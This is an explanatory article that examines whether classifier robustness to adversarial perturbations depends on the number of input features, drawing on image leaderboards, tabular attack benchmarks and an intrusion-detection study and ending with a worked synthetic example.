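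### What the image leaderboards show

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. To keep the tests reliable, they exclude defences that give random outputs, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. These are the best results that RobustBench lists for two datasets of equally sized images:

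| Dataset | Classes | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The training method and network design that perform best on CIFAR-100 reach 70.7% on CIFAR-10 under the same perturbation cap, 28 points higher than on CIFAR-100, even though d is the same for both datasets. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class, and either difference could make robust classification harder.

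Extra training data can also change robust accuracy substantially. One large CIFAR-10 network from 2020 reached 57.1% with the standard training images and 65.9% with additional ones. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) trained a larger model on far more images and raised the L-infinity record by 11.4 points, to about 71%. Input size played no part in that improvement. A gap of ten or twenty points between two image datasets is therefore too small to attribute to dimension unless the training data, model size and number of classes also match.

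Measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. A model called MeanSparse kept 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.1%. In a demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues measured 58% robust accuracy with ordinary PGD and 52% with a low-compute version of AutoAttack, using the same model and perturbation budget.

Results under one norm don't predict results under another. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of a small ConvNeXt, differing only in the first few layers, against L-infinity attacks. Their robust accuracy was almost the same at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 (48.6% and 49.5%), but differed by about 10 points at an L2 budget of 2 (38.0% and 48.4%) and at an L1 budget of 75 (14.9% and 24.5%).

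### How far apart the classes are

A budget can also be so large that no classifier can resist every attack within it. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differ by at most 2ε on every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same halfway image, so no classifier can classify both correctly under attack.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues checked whether this happens in standard image datasets. For each training and test image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the closest training image of another class. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the smallest distances were three to seven times the usual attack budgets. If images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, a boundary can fit between them that no attack within the budget can cross, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on all of these images.

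*OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes in Tiny ImageNet are also separate in L1, L2 and L-infinity distance. It measured these distances between features extracted by networks such as ResNet-50, so they can't be compared with a perturbation budget on pixels.

When d is large, wide separation between samples is weak evidence that a classifier can withstand attack. The L-infinity distance between two examples is their largest difference on any single feature, and among thousands of features at least one usually differs a lot. The earlier model of two Gaussian classes is an example, with 10,000 features, noise of variance 1 and class averages of 0.02 and −0.02 on each feature. An attacker with a cap of 0.05 can give both classes the same distribution, so no classifier does better than chance. Yet among 10,000 examples of each class, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 4.4 apart,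 88 times the cap. Pairs from the same class would be about as far apart.

If the measured separation is below 2ε, no classifier can be robust on those examples. A larger separation rules out only that obstacle and provides little evidence about robustness on new examples.

### Eleven tables

Tabular datasets range from a handful of columns to hundreds, so they might be a better place to look for an effect of dimension. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets. FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is roughly PGD without the random start, use an L-infinity cap. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) and DeepFool look for a small L2 change. DeepFool does this by repeatedly treating the decision boundary as flat and stepping towards it.

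The cap recorded for each model is the budget beyond which increases brought almost no further success. The table gives this cap for a standard neural network under FGSM. The values under PGD were the same.

| Dataset | Features | Rows | Clean accuracy | Cap where success levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 5,404 | 79% | 0.3 |
| Wine quality, red | 11 | 1,599 | 73% | 0.3 |
| Wine quality, white | 11 | 4,898 | 75% | 0.3 |
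| Electricity | 14 | 45,312 | 76% | 0.1 |
| house_16H | 16 | 22,784 | 86% | 0.1 |
| jm1 | 21 | 10,885 | 81% | 0.1 |
| Higgs | 28 | 1,000,000 | 72% | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 97% | 0.3 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 130,064 | 84% | 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 58 | 16,644 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Adult | 105 | 32,561 | 83% | 1 |

Among datasets with no more features than Higgs, the cap shrinks as the number of features grows, much as the theory for L-infinity attacks would suggest. The breast cancer data don't follow this pattern, and the two datasets with the most features require the largest caps.

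The purely numerical datasets, which exclude Electricity, COMPAS and Adult, separate more clearly by number of rows than by number of features. The four with more than 10,000 rows level off at 0.1 or below, and the four with fewer rows level off at 0.3. Scaling could explain part of this difference. He et al. rescaled each numerical column to run from 0 to 1, and a longer table usually contains more extreme values, which squeeze the rest together. For a normally distributed column, a cap of 0.1 is about 0.6 standard deviations with 569 rows and about 1 with a million.

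The models also trained for different numbers of updates. Each made 20 passes through its data in batches of 512, which comes to 20 updates for the breast cancer model and about 27,000 for the Higgs model. The benchmark has only eight numerical datasets and a few widely spaced budgets, so it can't separate these explanations from one another or from an effect of d.

The feature counts for Adult and COMPAS are also misleading. One-hot encoding turns Adult's eight categorical columns into 99 inputs, while only six inputs are numerical. When FGSM and BIM attacked neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, they changed at most 1% of the categorical inputs but between 72% and 99% of the numerical ones, so in practice they attacked six features in Adult and eight in COMPAS. He et al. suggest that one-hot encoding may dilute the perturbation. A simpler explanation is that the attacks were mostly limited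 to the few numerical columns, since a cap on each feature stays the same however many features there are.

### What the C&W percentages mean

On MiniBooNE, which has 50 features, the C&W attack changed 5–28% of the features. On datasets with fewer features, such as phoneme, it changed 50–74%. He et al. interpret this to mean that the attack is more selective in higher dimensions.

In absolute terms, though, C&W changed about 3 to 14 features on MiniBooNE and 3 or 4 of the five on phoneme. It didn't change fewer features on MiniBooNE, the dataset with more of them, and if the number changed stays the same, the percentage automatically falls as d grows. The breast cancer data don't fit the trend either, since every attack changed more than 80% of their 30 features.

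Failed attacks may also lower the percentages. C&W changed no features against the logistic regression models for phoneme and jm1, which suggests that the search found no adversarial example and returned the original inputs. If it also failed often on MiniBooNE, the average share of features changed would drop for a reason unrelated to selectivity.

### When success only repeats clean accuracy

An earlier study allows a comparison at the same cap. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, attacked models for five tables with an L-infinity cap of 0.3. These are the results for logistic regression under FGSM:

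| Dataset | Features after encoding | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| COMPAS | 23 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| German credit | 63 | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Adult | 102 | 85.3% | 85.0% |

Attack success rises steadily with the number of features if breast cancer is left out, but it stays within two points of clean accuracy in every row. The study counts success over all attacked inputs, so the most likely explanation is that a cap of 0.3 was enough to flip almost every prediction. With two classes, flipping every prediction makes only the originally correct ones wrong, so the success rate equals the clean accuracy. If so, success among inputs that the model had classified correctly would be close to 100% for all five datasets, with no trend by number of features.

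### Removing features from an intrusion detector

McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues report in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* that robustness falls as the number of features rises. They trained a classifier on CICIDS2017, a collection of labelled network traffic, to tell normal traffic from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. Its accuracy was 100% on clean data and 58.6% under FGSM.

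They then removed the feature that FGSM had changed most, retrained the classifier, and repeated these two steps. The best reduced set lost no clean accuracy and reached 78.6% under attack. With a cap of 0.05, cutting the input to about 50 features was enough to cancel the effect of FGSM. With a cap of 0.10, the input had to be cut to about 20 features, and with 0.15 even that wasn't enough.

This is better evidence about dimension than any comparison between separate tables, because the task stays the same and each model trains on its own set of features. But the improvement is uncertain, because the standard deviations across the five test splits were 15.0 and 8.2 points. The experiment also changes which features are used as well as how many, so removing the most exposed features first could help even if removing random ones did nothing. When McCarthy and colleagues instead added features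 from most to least important, accuracy under attack fluctuated but did not steadily decline.

They also found that smaller changes were enough when the model had more features, but they measured the size of a change as mean squared error. In the experiment with features in order of importance, the error was about 0.05 with 12 features and 0.04 with 20. Multiplying each error by the number of features and taking the square root gives L2 lengths of about 0.77 and 0.89, so the total change was larger with 20 features than with 12.

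### Columns that the attacker can't change freely

FGSM also altered traffic records in ways a real attacker couldn't. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that the destination address and port must stay the same for a packet to arrive, and that counts and other statistics must remain consistent with one another.

The model uses some columns that an attacker can't change, such as a date of birth or a past default. In a table with immutable columns, the attacker can change only k of the d features, and the k/d rule describes what to expect only if those k are a random selection.

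Other columns depend on one another. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. If a table has columns for weight, height and the index, the attacker can choose only two of the three values. The index can also limit how far weight can change. Suppose each column may change by 5% of its range, the weights span 100 kg and the index spans 30 points. Weight alone could rise by 5 kg, but for someone 1.7 m tall that would raise the index by 1.73, above its cap of 1.5, so the attacker has to stop at about 4.3 kg.

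Both kinds of rule can only reduce the attacker's options, so an attack that ignores them overstates the damage. But following the rules may understate it, because valid changes are harder to find.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy faced the second problem in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. They attacked four tabular datasets with an L2 budget of 0.5 and required every altered row to obey the rules of its domain. In the credit data, for example, a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months. Their attack first uses gradients, then a genetic search that recombines candidate changes and selects among them. The table shows results for one of their five network designs, a regularization learning network, at two search lengths.

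| Dataset | Features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100 search rounds | Robust accuracy, 1,000 search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 28 | 68.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phishing links | 63 | 94.4% | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| Hospital survival | 186 | 77.5% | 60.9% | 56.7% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 97.8% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

After 100 rounds of search, each increase in the number of features seems to protect the model from a fixed L2 budget, but after 1,000 rounds the model with the most features has no robustness. The effect varies between networks, since two of the other designs still kept about 95% on the botnet data after the longer search.

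The botnet dataset has 756 features and 360 rules, two of which require totals over 90 features to match exactly. The gradient attack alone never succeeded on this dataset against any of the five model designs. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only the 34 rules that limit the number of bytes per packet, the same attack reduced one design's accuracy from 95.1% to 0%. The attack had failed more because of the rules than because of the number of features.

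### A procedure for fair comparisons

These failures suggest what a comparison between datasets should include.

1. **Norm, units and scaling.** Itzhakev and colleagues point out that L2 and L-infinity sizes only make sense if all features are numerical and share a scale. Measuring each numerical column in standard deviations depends less on a few extreme rows than scaling by the range. The report should also say which columns the attacker can change and how it counts d. Simonetto and colleagues give the credit data 28 features in one place and 47, after one-hot encoding, in another.

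2. **A range of budgets.** The curve should start at zero budget, so that readers can see the clean accuracy, and continue until the attack succeeds on nearly everything. Simonetto and colleagues' results for another network design show why. At an L2 budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 81% on phishing links and 70% on hospital survival. At a budget of 1, it was 16% and 50%. The first comparison mostly reflects clean accuracy, which was 93% and 78%.

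3. **A check on the attack.** If measured success falls as the budget grows, the attack is failing. In *TabAttackBench*, BIM's success against one transformer model on MiniBooNE dropped from 100% to about 40% at the largest caps. Smaller steps and twice as many of them removed the drop. An attack may need this kind of tuning separately for each d.

4. **Minimum distances, raw and divided by d^(1/p).** The raw L1 or L2 distance matters to an attacker who pays for the total change, and the divided one shows the typical change per feature. An L-infinity distance is the same either way.

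5. **Random noise of the same size.** If noise does nearly as much harm as the attack, the model is unstable in general or the budget is too large to be interesting. In *TabAttackBench*, Gaussian noise reached a success rate of up to 65.9%, partly because the count includes inputs that the model already had wrong. This baseline is especially informative with few features, because the √d gap between an attack and noise is then small (at most 2.2 times for a linear model with five features).

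6. **The separation between classes.** The distance between nearest examples of different classes shows whether the budget is impossible to resist. The distance between class averages on each feature, relative to the noise, shows how much of the evidence the budget can remove.

7. **Different values of d within one dataset.** The experimenter removes random features, retrains the model and repeats the attack, preferably with several random selections at each size. This is the only step that tests dimension itself.

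### Two invented datasets

Suppose dataset A has 10 features and dataset B has 1,000. All the features are numerical, independent and standardised to a noise level of 1, and the attacker can change all of them. The two classes average 0.5 and −0.5 on every feature in A, and 0.08 and −0.08 on every feature in B. As in the earlier Gaussian example, a linear classifier gives every feature the same weight.

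The table shows accuracy under a range of L-infinity caps. The last column shows the same test on B after retraining on only ten randomly chosen features.

| L-infinity cap | A, 10 features | B, 1,000 features | B cut to 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 99.4% | 60.0% |
| 0.02 | 93.5% | 97.1% | 57.5% |
| 0.08 | 90.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.12 | 88.5% | 10.3% | 45.0% |

Which dataset appears more robust depends on the cap, with B ahead at 0.02 and behind at 0.08. Under an L2 budget of 1, B is ahead again, with 93.7% against 71.9%.

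The median L2 distance to the decision boundary is 1.6 for A and 2.5 for B. Dividing by √d gives 0.5 for A and 0.08 for B, which are also the L-infinity distances because the weights are equal. An attacker therefore needs a larger total change in L2 to fool the model for B, but a much smaller change to each feature.

Random changes of 0.08 per feature lower either model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. An attack capped at 0.08 per feature removes 16% of the distance between the class averages in A and all of it in B. When the cap is set to half of that distance, 0.25 for A and 0.04 for B, accuracy is 78.5% for A and 89.7% for B.

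The last column separates the effect of the number of features from the effect of their quality. At a cap of 0.08, B is 41 points below A, and cutting it to ten features doesn't change that, so the whole gap comes from the weaker signal in each of B's features. At 0.12 the gap is 78 points, and removing 990 features narrows it by 35. At 0.02 the same removal lowers B's robust accuracy by about 40 points, because the model needs those features to tell the classes apart at all.
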